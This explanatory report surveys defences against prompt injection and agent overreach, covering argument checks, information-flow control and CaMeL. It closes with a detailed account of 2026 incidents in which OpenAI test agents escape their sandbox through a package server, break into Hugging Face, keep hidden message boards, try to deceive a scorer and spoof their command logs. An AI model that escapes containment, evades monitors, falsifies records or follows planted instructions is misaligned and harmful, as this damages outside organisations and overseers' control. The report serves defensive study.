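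*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines public code from LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. These common toolkits all let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks the values in each call against a policy by default, leaving that check to the developer.

Mellafe Zuvic's tool, ScopeGate, makes this check without a model. The requested tool must be on a list of allowed tools, and arguments such as the receiving account must match approved values. Payments have a ceiling, and actions that must not run twice need a key that prevents repetition. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including calls that cause an error. The policy must come from the operator, never from a model's output.

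In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default setup changed the payout account to the attacker's, while ScopeGate refused the identical call. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. These are small tests by the tool's author. They also exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" because a simple comparison does not recognise it as exceeding the ceiling.

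Rules on a tool's arguments help only if they are tight enough. *Progent* (2025) has a model write the rules for each task, and reports that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. A filter that checked only tool names did worse on both security and usefulness. But Sharma and colleagues tested Progent and other defences on calls that no agent had proposed, and found that Progent would have let the agent set the rent to 0.01 as well as to the correct amount, 1,200. Claude Code's auto mode accepted 1,200 and refused 0.01, while CaMeL, a defence that tracks data, refused even the correct amount.

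The rent payment shows why a defence can have a low attack success rate and still allow more than the task needs. An attack also counts as a failure when the model ignores the injection and never makes the harmful call, even if the defence would have allowed the call. The rent payment is only one of 97 tasks, which isn't enough to rank these defences.

### Mandatory access control

Ordinary file permissions let a file's owner, or any program running as the owner, decide who else may use the file. With mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that users and their programs can't change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to agents in a system called SEAgent.

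SEAgent labels each tool by the kind of action it performs, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are personal or come from an untrusted source. It also records which agents and tools have passed information to each other. One rule blocks a sensitive write if the agent has received unfiltered content from outside.

Looking at the whole path helps when one agent misuses another. In one demonstration, a user installed a third-party web search agent that had no access to the door lock. Its hidden instructions told it to ask the smart lock agent to open the front door, which it did. The request would have passed a check on the lock agent's permissions, because that agent is allowed to unlock doors. SEAgent can apply a rule to the path from an untrusted agent through a trusted one to the lock.

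SEAgent blocked every attack in the benchmarks that Ji and colleagues used, but some of its design choices weaken it. It permits any call that no rule matches, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. A user who sees a warning can choose to allow the same pattern permanently, so part of the policy isn't mandatory. SEAgent also assumes that agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker prompts them to. OpenAI's and AISI's tests give good reason to doubt that, so an administrator should add rules for actions that no attacker prompted.

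### Separating the proposal from the approval

Many companies do not let the employee who requests a payment also approve it. The equivalent for agents is to let the model propose an action and have software outside its control authorise it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) reports a test of this, using a planner that drafted actions, a gate that judged them against fixed rules, an executor that ran the approved ones and an auditor that reviewed the record.

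Jing built 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Eight versions of the system added protections in stages. The main results concern the 117 disguised operations that could have run.

| Version | Disguised attacks that got through |
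|---|---|
| Direct execution, with no check | 98.3% |
| Rules that match command text | 43.6% |
| Four separate roles, with exact approvals | 30.8% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The last two versions differ only in whether they include the sandbox. Without it, 36 of the 117 attacks got through the separation of duties, and adding it stopped 27 of those. The gate had missed attacks that were disguised, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual way or using Python instead of the shell, but these disguises made no difference to the sandbox.

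At first the gate approved only a description of an action, so an attacker could swap the file between approval and execution. Jing then tied each approval to the file's exact bytes, which the executor checked again before running it. This raised the share of approval-process attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but made no difference to the disguised attacks. Approvals also had to be single-use, because an earlier version accepted the same one twice.

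The fall to 7.7% is promising, but most of the results came from modelling what the system would permit rather than running the actions. When Jing ran some of the commands against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that tested it took effect, or 7.6%. The model had also predicted five successes, but none of them was among the five that occurred. In one that did occur, the agent deleted a file outside its workspace. The sandbox blocked all writes outside the workspace, but it blocked deletions only on the same storage volume as the workspace.

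The complete system also refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%), partly because the gate allowed work in temporary folders but the sandbox did not. Jing worked alone on a single Windows machine, and the paper is a preprint, so the percentages may not apply to other systems. Comparing the results with and without the sandbox is more useful than relying on the exact rates.

Jing also instructed three models to require approval for anything dangerous, then asked them to decide whether to carry out actions. The models let through 94.7% of the disguised attacks, but that figure includes cases where a model asked for confirmation, because Jing assumed the agent would approve its own request. An attentive person would often catch more of the attacks. The assumption is more realistic in unattended systems where agents can approve each other's work, so adding a second agent does not automatically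 provide separation of duties.

### An agent that pays expense claims

Suppose a company uses an agent to check employees' receipts against its expense rules and pay the valid claims. At first, the agent logs in as the finance manager. The company then narrows the agent's permissions, as shown in the table. The amounts are invented.

| Authority | Using the finance manager's login | After narrowing |
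|---|---|---|
| Email | Read, send and delete any message | Send a standard reply to the claimant |
| Records | Read and change accounts, salaries and bank details | Read the current claim and the expense rules |
| Payments | Up to £50,000 each, to anyone | Up to £200 per claim, only to the claimant's account on file |
| Total payments | No limit | £600 per employee a month and £2,000 a day overall |
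| Duration | Until someone changes the login | Ten minutes, for one claim |
| Worst outcomes | Repeated large thefts, diverted salaries, leaked or destroyed records | False small claims, wrongly rejected claims, misuse of details on receipts |

The agent no longer has the bank login. It sends a claim number and an amount to a separate payment service, which looks up the claimant's account, checks the limits and makes the payment. An instruction hidden in a receipt can't send the money to a new account, because the agent has nowhere to enter one. A person handles claims above £200.

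Sharma and colleagues' scoring gives an irreversible payment or an irreversible effect on a third party 27 times the weight of a reversible read. On that scale, it makes sense to restrict access to payments and bank details before restricting which expense rules the agent can see.

The payment service also has to keep running totals, because otherwise an agent could make any number of £200 payments without breaking the limit for a single claim. The monthly limit stops a dishonest employee who learns how to fool the agent from taking more than £600 a month. An outsider can cause a wrong payment but can't receive it unless an employee helps.

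A faulty agent could still pay out £2,000 a day, or £40,000 over 20 working days, which is most of what it could once have sent in a single payment. If an accountant reviews the payments every five working days instead of once a month, the company can lose at most £10,000 before a review.

The agent could still pay false claims because it needs permission to pay small claims. The payment service can't distinguish a £45 taxi ride that never happened from a real one, since both claims have the right employee, the right account and an ordinary amount. The company could take away this permission and have the agent prepare payments for someone to approve, but that person would have to check the receipts.

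## Can a system stay safe when an agent follows instructions planted in what it reads?

A system can stay safe from planted instructions to the extent that software outside the model controls which data may influence which actions. The best designs of this kind assume that the model will follow some of the instructions it reads, yet they stopped nearly every attack in tests. They also block many legitimate tasks and can't detect false information in what the agent reads.

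### Instructions and data in one stream

A model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and the text of any email or web page as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), so it can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from, according to Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs a stranger's text as a command. Database engineers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

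Language models have no such separation. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions inside them, but the model still processes the markers and the text together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past such markers, and conjectures that they always will. Newer models resist injection far better than older ones, but they still sometimes fail.

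Some developers filter out suspicious text before the model reads it. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. A filter called PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Ma and colleagues then had another model rewrite the attacks over six rounds, using only the number of successes as feedback, and 28.0% got through.

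Filters struggle partly because the line between instructions and data depends on the task. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the bill supplies only the amount and the payee, but when a user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list, the list also determines the actions, so a planted entry can look like any other. On open-ended tasks like this, the rewritten attacks succeeded against PIGuard in 54.2% of cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. The open-ended figure comes from only 24 cases, but the agent was also more vulnerable on these tasks without any defence.

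### Powers that should not meet

Access control doesn't stop an agent from following planted instructions, because it checks each request separately. An email assistant needs permission to read the inbox and send messages. If a stranger emails it an instruction to forward a password-reset message, those permissions allow both the reading and the sending. To stop the theft, a check would have to detect that the outgoing text came from private mail or that a stranger's text led to the request.

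Willison advises against giving an agent all three parts of what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The last is easy to grant by accident. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which text in a document or website planted instructions in the app's stored memories. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to an attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data. Willison notes that vendors usually respond to such reports by blocking the specific route the data took, but they can't protect users who combine tools from different makers.

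Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's. The Rule of Two covers a planted instruction to delete the inbox, which falls outside the trifecta because deleting email sends nothing out. An agent that needs all three properties must either start a new session with an empty context or get approval for its actions from a person or another reliable check.

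Meta suggests that an email assistant could comply by reading messages only from trusted senders, working in a test environment with no real mail, or sending only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another partway through a task. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before opening internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because the web text stays in the agent's context.

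The rule is easy to apply, and Parkinson and colleagues' permission leases enforce much the same rule. But it is coarse. A useful email assistant needs all three properties for most of its work, and Meta admits that agents running in the background, where approvals are disruptive, will be hard to fit within the rule. It also doesn't cover harm that starts without an injection, such as the PocketOS deletion.

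### Two models and a fixed plan

A system can keep all three powers if untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models: a privileged model that takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes data between them.

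Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it in a variable and returns only the variable's name. The privileged model then requests a summary of that variable. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary in another variable, and shows it to the user on the privileged model's instruction. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it can only produce a bad summary.

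A bad summary can still do harm, for example by persuading the user to paste private text into a website. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant more complicated and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection.

In the related plan-then-execute design, a model lists the tool calls for a task before the agent reads anything untrusted. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) adds a monitor that compares each call with the expected sequence and blocks any that don't match. If the user wants an emailed summary of product reviews, the plan contains a call to fetch the reviews and another to send the email, so an instruction planted in a review can't add a payment.

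Such designs are deliberately less flexible. The paper that Willison discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes them as preventing agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". An agent debugging a program, for instance, can't list its steps in advance because each one depends on the last error message.

Fixing the list of actions in advance also doesn't fix the data those actions use. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a flaw that other researchers found in his design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans correctly, but the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes. Anyone who can write in the notes can make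 it return a different address, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker while still following the plan.

### One email through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, closes this gap by also tracking the data. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted version of Python. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program, records which values each new value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

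In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The program has three steps.

| Step | What the interpreter records | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email | The text came from outside, so it is untrusted | Nothing: fetching is always allowed |
| Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address | The address came from the email, so it is untrusted too | The answer must be in the form of an email address |
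| Send the reminder to that address | The wording came from the user's request, but the recipient came from the email | The recipient must be a known, trusted address, or the user must approve it |

Suppose an attacker wrote the email and hid two instructions in it. The first is to forward the whole inbox. This fails because the program has no step that does it, the quarantined model has no tools, and the privileged model never receives the instruction. The second is to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model may do so, and the answer passes as a valid email address. But at the last step, the interpreter finds that the recipient came from an untrusted email and isn't on the user's list, so it asks the user before sending the reminder. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change a variable's value, and CaMeL's policy restricts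 what that value can be used for.

The interpreter would show the user the same question if Bob had a new address and the email were genuine. It tracks the address's source but not its owner, so the user still has to notice when the address is wrong.

CaMeL can also record who may read a piece of data. In the meeting notes example, a policy could allow the document to be sent only to people who already have access to it, which would stop the theft even if the user never saw a prompt.

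### How labels spread

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s. The label on a piece of data usually answers two questions: could someone untrustworthy have influenced this data, and who may read it? Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two marks in their examples, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value can have neither, either or both. When a program combines several inputs, the result gets every mark that any of them had:

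label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ … ∪ label(input n)

If the label instead lists the people who may read the data, the result's label lists only those who may read every input. If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, a summary of both files can go only to Bob.

In ordinary code, an engineer can often see that an input did not affect a particular output and leave that input's label off the output. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, because any part of its context may affect any part of its answer. Suppose a model has a trusted calendar and a spam email in its context and proposes a meeting at three o'clock. The spam may have influenced the choice of time, even if the time appears to come from the calendar. The answer therefore has to inherit the labels of everything in the context, and so does everything the model writes later in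 the same conversation.

Labels that spread like this soon make an agent useless. After it reads one web page, all its later output is labelled untrusted, and a strict policy would refuse every payment or message. The two-model pattern avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft planner that tracks both kinds of label and can hide selected information from the model. In Garby and colleagues' language, a program can copy a conversation, have the model read an untrusted document in the copy, and discard the copy. The answer keeps its label, but the main conversation stays trusted unless the answer is added to it.

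A program can also leak a secret by what it does. If it emails a stranger only when the account balance is above a threshold, the stranger can learn something about the balance even if the message doesn't mention it. A label therefore has to cover the decision to act as well as the contents of the action.

CaMeL blocks this case, but Garby and colleagues found subtler ones that it misses. A step that a program skips because of a secret can reveal the secret, but CaMeL labels only the steps that run. CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop it doesn't track, and each rerun can reveal a little more. It also treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer text. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that secrets can't affect public results except through whether a program finishes. The proof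 rules out the kinds of error they found in CaMeL, but the protection works only if developers label each data source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

### Who may make an exception

Many ordinary requests require information flows that a strict policy forbids. For example, to pay a bill, an agent must let text from the bill determine where the money goes. Information-flow systems therefore allow exceptions, called endorsement when they accept untrusted data as trusted and declassification when they release secret data.

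The user can authorise exceptions as they come up, as in the email example. The CaMeL paper warns that users asked many such questions get tired and approve everything. It also lists the work of writing and maintaining policies as a limitation.

A developer can also write general rules for exceptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) allows consequential actions only if untrusted data hasn't influenced the decision to take them. A tool that sends data out may run if it meets that condition or if the recipient is allowed to read the data. An agent can therefore release a secret at its user's request, but not because of instructions on a web page.

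Another common rule is to accept an untrusted answer if it can take only a few values. Willison's 2023 design passes the quarantined model's output to the privileged model if it is one of a fixed set of categories, since a category name can't contain a new instruction. This limits the attacker's choices, but controlling a single yes or no can still be enough for an attack, for example if the question is whether an invoice is genuine.

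Garby and colleagues let the planner write exceptions into its program, but only before the agent has read anything untrusted. Their agent, RANDORI, first tries its program on an invented version of the world, where it can make corrections without an attacker's influence. It then runs the finished program on the real data. An attacker can't add exceptions at that stage, but can exploit the ones already in the program.

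### The cost in refused tasks

CaMeL's creators wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as much more secure on that benchmark than filtering the tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Later tests confirmed its security but found a larger drop.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks on and off. They ran RANDORI with its checks always on. The table shows the results for the two models they tested with both systems.

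| System | Tasks completed without attacks, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without attacks, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| RANDORI, checks on | 75% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |

Even with its checks off, CaMeL still has two models and a program written in advance, so the top row doesn't show how an undefended agent performs. Ma and colleagues' rewritten attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini. Much of CaMeL's protection comes from separating the two models. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that a program written for the user's task would never use.

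CaMeL's separation failed twice on such attacks, both times when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could run any tool the file named, which gave the file's author the control the design was meant to withhold. The policy blocked these attacks when it was on.

With so few tasks, the true completion rate behind the 37.5% could be anywhere from about 11% to 64%. But the drop fits other evidence. In a test on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on. TypeGuard, a 2026 system that checks agents' programs using the type system of the language Haskell, completed 15 without policies and 8 with them. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of their five models.

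*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will fail fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. Better planning would help when a task fails because of a faulty program, but it wouldn't prevent most of the failures in Garby and colleagues' test. The same models completed far more tasks there once the policy was off. A payment whose amount comes from an untrusted file breaks the policy however well a model plans it. This is probably also why CaMeL refused the correct new rent in Sharma and colleagues' test.

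RANDORI's ability to make exceptions explains only part of its lead over CaMeL. Without exceptions, its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% on Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% on MiMo-v2.5, where CaMeL's rate was 37.5% with its checks on. RANDORI also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain some of the remaining difference. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on RANDORI succeeded, both through an exception. Garby and colleagues built RANDORI and tested it only on the banking tasks.

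ROPE, another 2026 system, accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value back to the user. Ma and colleagues, some of whom also developed ROPE, tested it on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 43.3% of tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence, and reduced the success rate of rewritten attacks from 59.1% to 2.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 25.0%, compared with 36.7% without a defence. Progent, which restricts tools and their arguments, completed only 6.7% and 1.7% of tasks on these models, and an agent that does so little can easily have a low attack success rate.

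A defense that reduces how many tasks an agent completes is harder to justify when the model already resists most attacks. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, but DRIFT, another system that restricts what the agent may do, cut the share of tasks it completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. That reduction isn't worth accepting if an attack on the agent could do little damage, but it may be if the agent handles payments.

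### False data and untrustworthy planners

Both of RANDORI's failures came from the same attack. The user asked the agent to read a text file and pay the bill it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user had asked, using false data. A policy can either block all payments based on such files, including those for genuine bills, or allow them despite the risk. Labels record where a claim came from, but even a trusted source can be wrong.

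The CaMeL paper describes the same payment case and excludes it from the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop. Garby and colleagues argue that such cases have now appeared in several independent systems and reflect a limit of information-flow control rather than a weakness of one design. Other checks, such as a payment ceiling or a list of approved payees, can reduce the damage because they don't depend on trusting the file.

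Tracking data also requires tools whose effects software can interpret. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES rely on such tools, while a browser agent mostly clicks and types. A rule about clicks is of little use, because the same click can open a menu or buy a car. They describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, which show what an action is for. Each website's developers have to supply information about what its requests mean.

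All these designs trust the planner more than the data. CaMeL shows the planner only the user's request, which protects it from instructions planted by others but doesn't help if the planner is misaligned or makes a mistake. The planner can write a harmful program without reading any planted text, and the interpreter will run every step the policy allows. If the policy restricts only outgoing messages, the planner can delete the user's files.

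Labels can even help a misaligned planner. An address that the planner writes into its program hasn't come from an email or a web page, so a policy that looks only for untrusted sources would accept it. An exception that releases secrets whenever no untrusted data is involved would also apply. Garby and colleagues show that if a program contains no exceptions, even a fully compromised model has to comply with the checks in the tools. But they acknowledge that an over-permissive planner can write exceptions freely unless the harness restricts them. A developer who doesn't trust the planner therefore has to label its output as untrusted too, and have someone else write any exceptions.

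## What happened when AI developers' test environments failed in 2026?

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test got out of their environment through the server that supplied them with software, then broke into Hugging Face. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real organisations during tests that should have been offline. OpenAI's agents had to find holes in partly effective isolation, while Anthropic's models used an internet connection left open by mistake.

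### The isolation OpenAI intended

OpenAI trains and tests its research models in containers, using a separate container for each run. The container gives the agent a working computer, and other controls determine what the agent can reach over the network. Some runs should have no internet access, while others need to read web pages or install software packages.

OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. Containers requested packages from Artifactory, so they never had to contact public package sites. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, points out in Gold's *What went wrong* (2026) that the sandbox was therefore not completely cut off. Although an agent couldn't connect to the internet directly, it could send requests to Artifactory, which could.

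### Two months of warnings

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch material from outside. This is server-side request forgery, in which a server becomes a "confused deputy" by making a request for someone who couldn't make it directly. The attempt failed, but it happened to leave a file on Artifactory.

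Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note in Artifactory on purpose, asking others to upload the file if they found it. Other agents discovered such notes the next day and started adding their own. They could write files there without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them shared Artifactory credentials.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a request-forgery weakness in Artifactory, partly because of information in the notes. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

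On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens to become its administrators. Over the following days, they used that access to run their own code on the server.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was systematically scanning the research network for open services. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the run, and it continued. Such scanning is ordinary in a hacking test, which may be why it didn't alarm them.

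Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and software that could run commands, and took the server offline. They removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked known vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days before the server came down.

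The repairs kept agents off the internet for less than two days, from early on 6 July, when the rebuilt server went online, until just after midnight on 8 July. That afternoon the agents set up a new message board, writing messages in folder names. OpenAI had trained the model behind these agents during the weeks when the first board was in use, and it later found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. Rebuilding the server could remove what the agents had left on it but not the habit, because that was in the model's parameters.

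### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which played the main role. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. On 9 July, two agents running the research model separately gained root access to the virtual machine that their sandbox ran in. Network controls stopped the second agent from connecting to the internet, so it went through Artifactory instead.

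Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, writes that the sandbox walls held and the weakness was in the trusted service. That fairly describes how the agents got online, but not the whole environment, because two agents had already taken over the layer around their sandbox.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, an agent published a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose their own secrets when they processed it. Agents were then able to run commands on the servers through another weakness of the same general kind, in which a server trusts instructions in uploaded data. Miner leaves open whether the agents got in through a malicious dataset, as Hugging Face said, or through exposed credentials and other vulnerabilities, as OpenAI first said. According to OpenAI's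 technical report, the agents used all of them, which largely settles the question.

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from one worker (a machine or process that handles datasets) to administrator-level control across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together). In total they ran code on 41 production workers, took production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July an agent also altered a private repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but the change never reached production.

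Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to Gold's *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack while investigating an attack on its own systems by other agents. On 19 July, these agents used a recently published Linux kernel bug to escape an Artifactory container and take control of the host machine. They then gained administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's cloud, and an alert about unusual identity requests started the investigation. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already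 replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts its models had created and shut down 311 repositories they had used for messages.

### Why the agents kept probing

No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, because the software flaw they specified couldn't be exploited in the way the task required.

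But impossible tasks don't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face in particular. The best evidence on that is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

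Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right answer for any task. The agents didn't submit these answers, because they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the check they expected. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work and seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

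OpenAI says instead that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. That fits the requests for test material that agents posted on 8 July. For the attack itself, Wijk and colleagues' account is more convincing because it follows the projects the agents were coordinating at the time. On that account, keeping the answers off Hugging Face might not have prevented the intrusion.

Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. The board made this minority dangerous, because credentials that one agent found were available to all the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents in 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. A calculation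 that treats each run as an independent chance of escape would not have accounted for this coordination.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of what they did. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful small-scale "spoofing", in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs given to its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the logs accurately recorded commands that no longer did what they appeared to do. Investigators should therefore also have records made outside the agent's environment, such as a network gateway's logs.

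Wijk and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their work. It covered mostly 7 to 13 July, and left out both the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's repairs. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

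According to The Decoder, METR has since asked for more access, so that investigators can run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Access to training data would help most in this case, because OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training and nobody outside the company has checked that.

### The same failure in terms of design principles

Complete mediation would have required checking every request Artifactory made for an agent, including whether the destination was a package site, as well as direct connections from the containers. This is better than blocking known holes. In early July, OpenAI closed the vulnerable paths it had found, but the agents soon found others. With fail-safe defaults, the server would have refused every kind of request not needed to install a package.

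Least privilege failed in several places. Many runs used the same Artifactory credential, and a bug allowed anyone who held it to become an administrator. An agent that could run code on the server could also read the key that signed administrator tokens and use it to make new tokens. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found some of that key material still in a part of the cache that anyone could read, and they regained control without repeating the original attack. Similarly, at Hugging Face, credentials from machines that processed strangers' datasets led to much more powerful ones.

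Least privilege wouldn't have prevented the second message board, though. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents needed only the permissions for installing packages, because Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. In Lampson's terms, the cache was a storage channel between agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other. Closing that channel requires a separate cache for each run, or one whose contents agents can't influence. The notes were also untrusted input, and they led agents working on unrelated tasks to join an attack. An information-flow policy would have labelled everything an agent did after reading them as influenced by an untrusted source.

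The agents also tried an attack that didn't depend on leaving the sandbox. They replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with their own so that OpenAI's testing system would load and run it. OpenAI found no sign that anything did. Miner describes the same weakness in coding products, citing the security company Pillar Security. In July, Pillar published findings against Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, in which an agent stayed in its sandbox and wrote a file that trusted software outside later ran. In the Cursor case, the file set up a hook, and Cursor has fixed the problem. A boundary therefore has to cover both outgoing connections and anything inside it that trusted software will read.

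### Missing safeguards and OpenAI's repairs

The agents ran without the cyber classifiers, system prompts and auto-review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's later comparison suggests that the agents would have attacked outside systems far less often with the product setup. The isolation therefore mattered more here than it would in a product.

OpenAI also was not monitoring these agents' chain of thought as they worked. It had concentrated such monitoring on its staff's coding agents. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but on 27 June people did receive an alert and let the run continue. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. It is also working on software to stop a test if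 nobody responds.

In response to the failures, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment and moved all its workloads into small virtual machines. High-risk workloads may no longer have internet access, directly or through another service, except for a cached service for specific work. Two separate layers of network control now restrict them, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is setting tripwires and using its own models to search for weaknesses. Some of this work was still in progress when OpenAI published the plan on 26 August.

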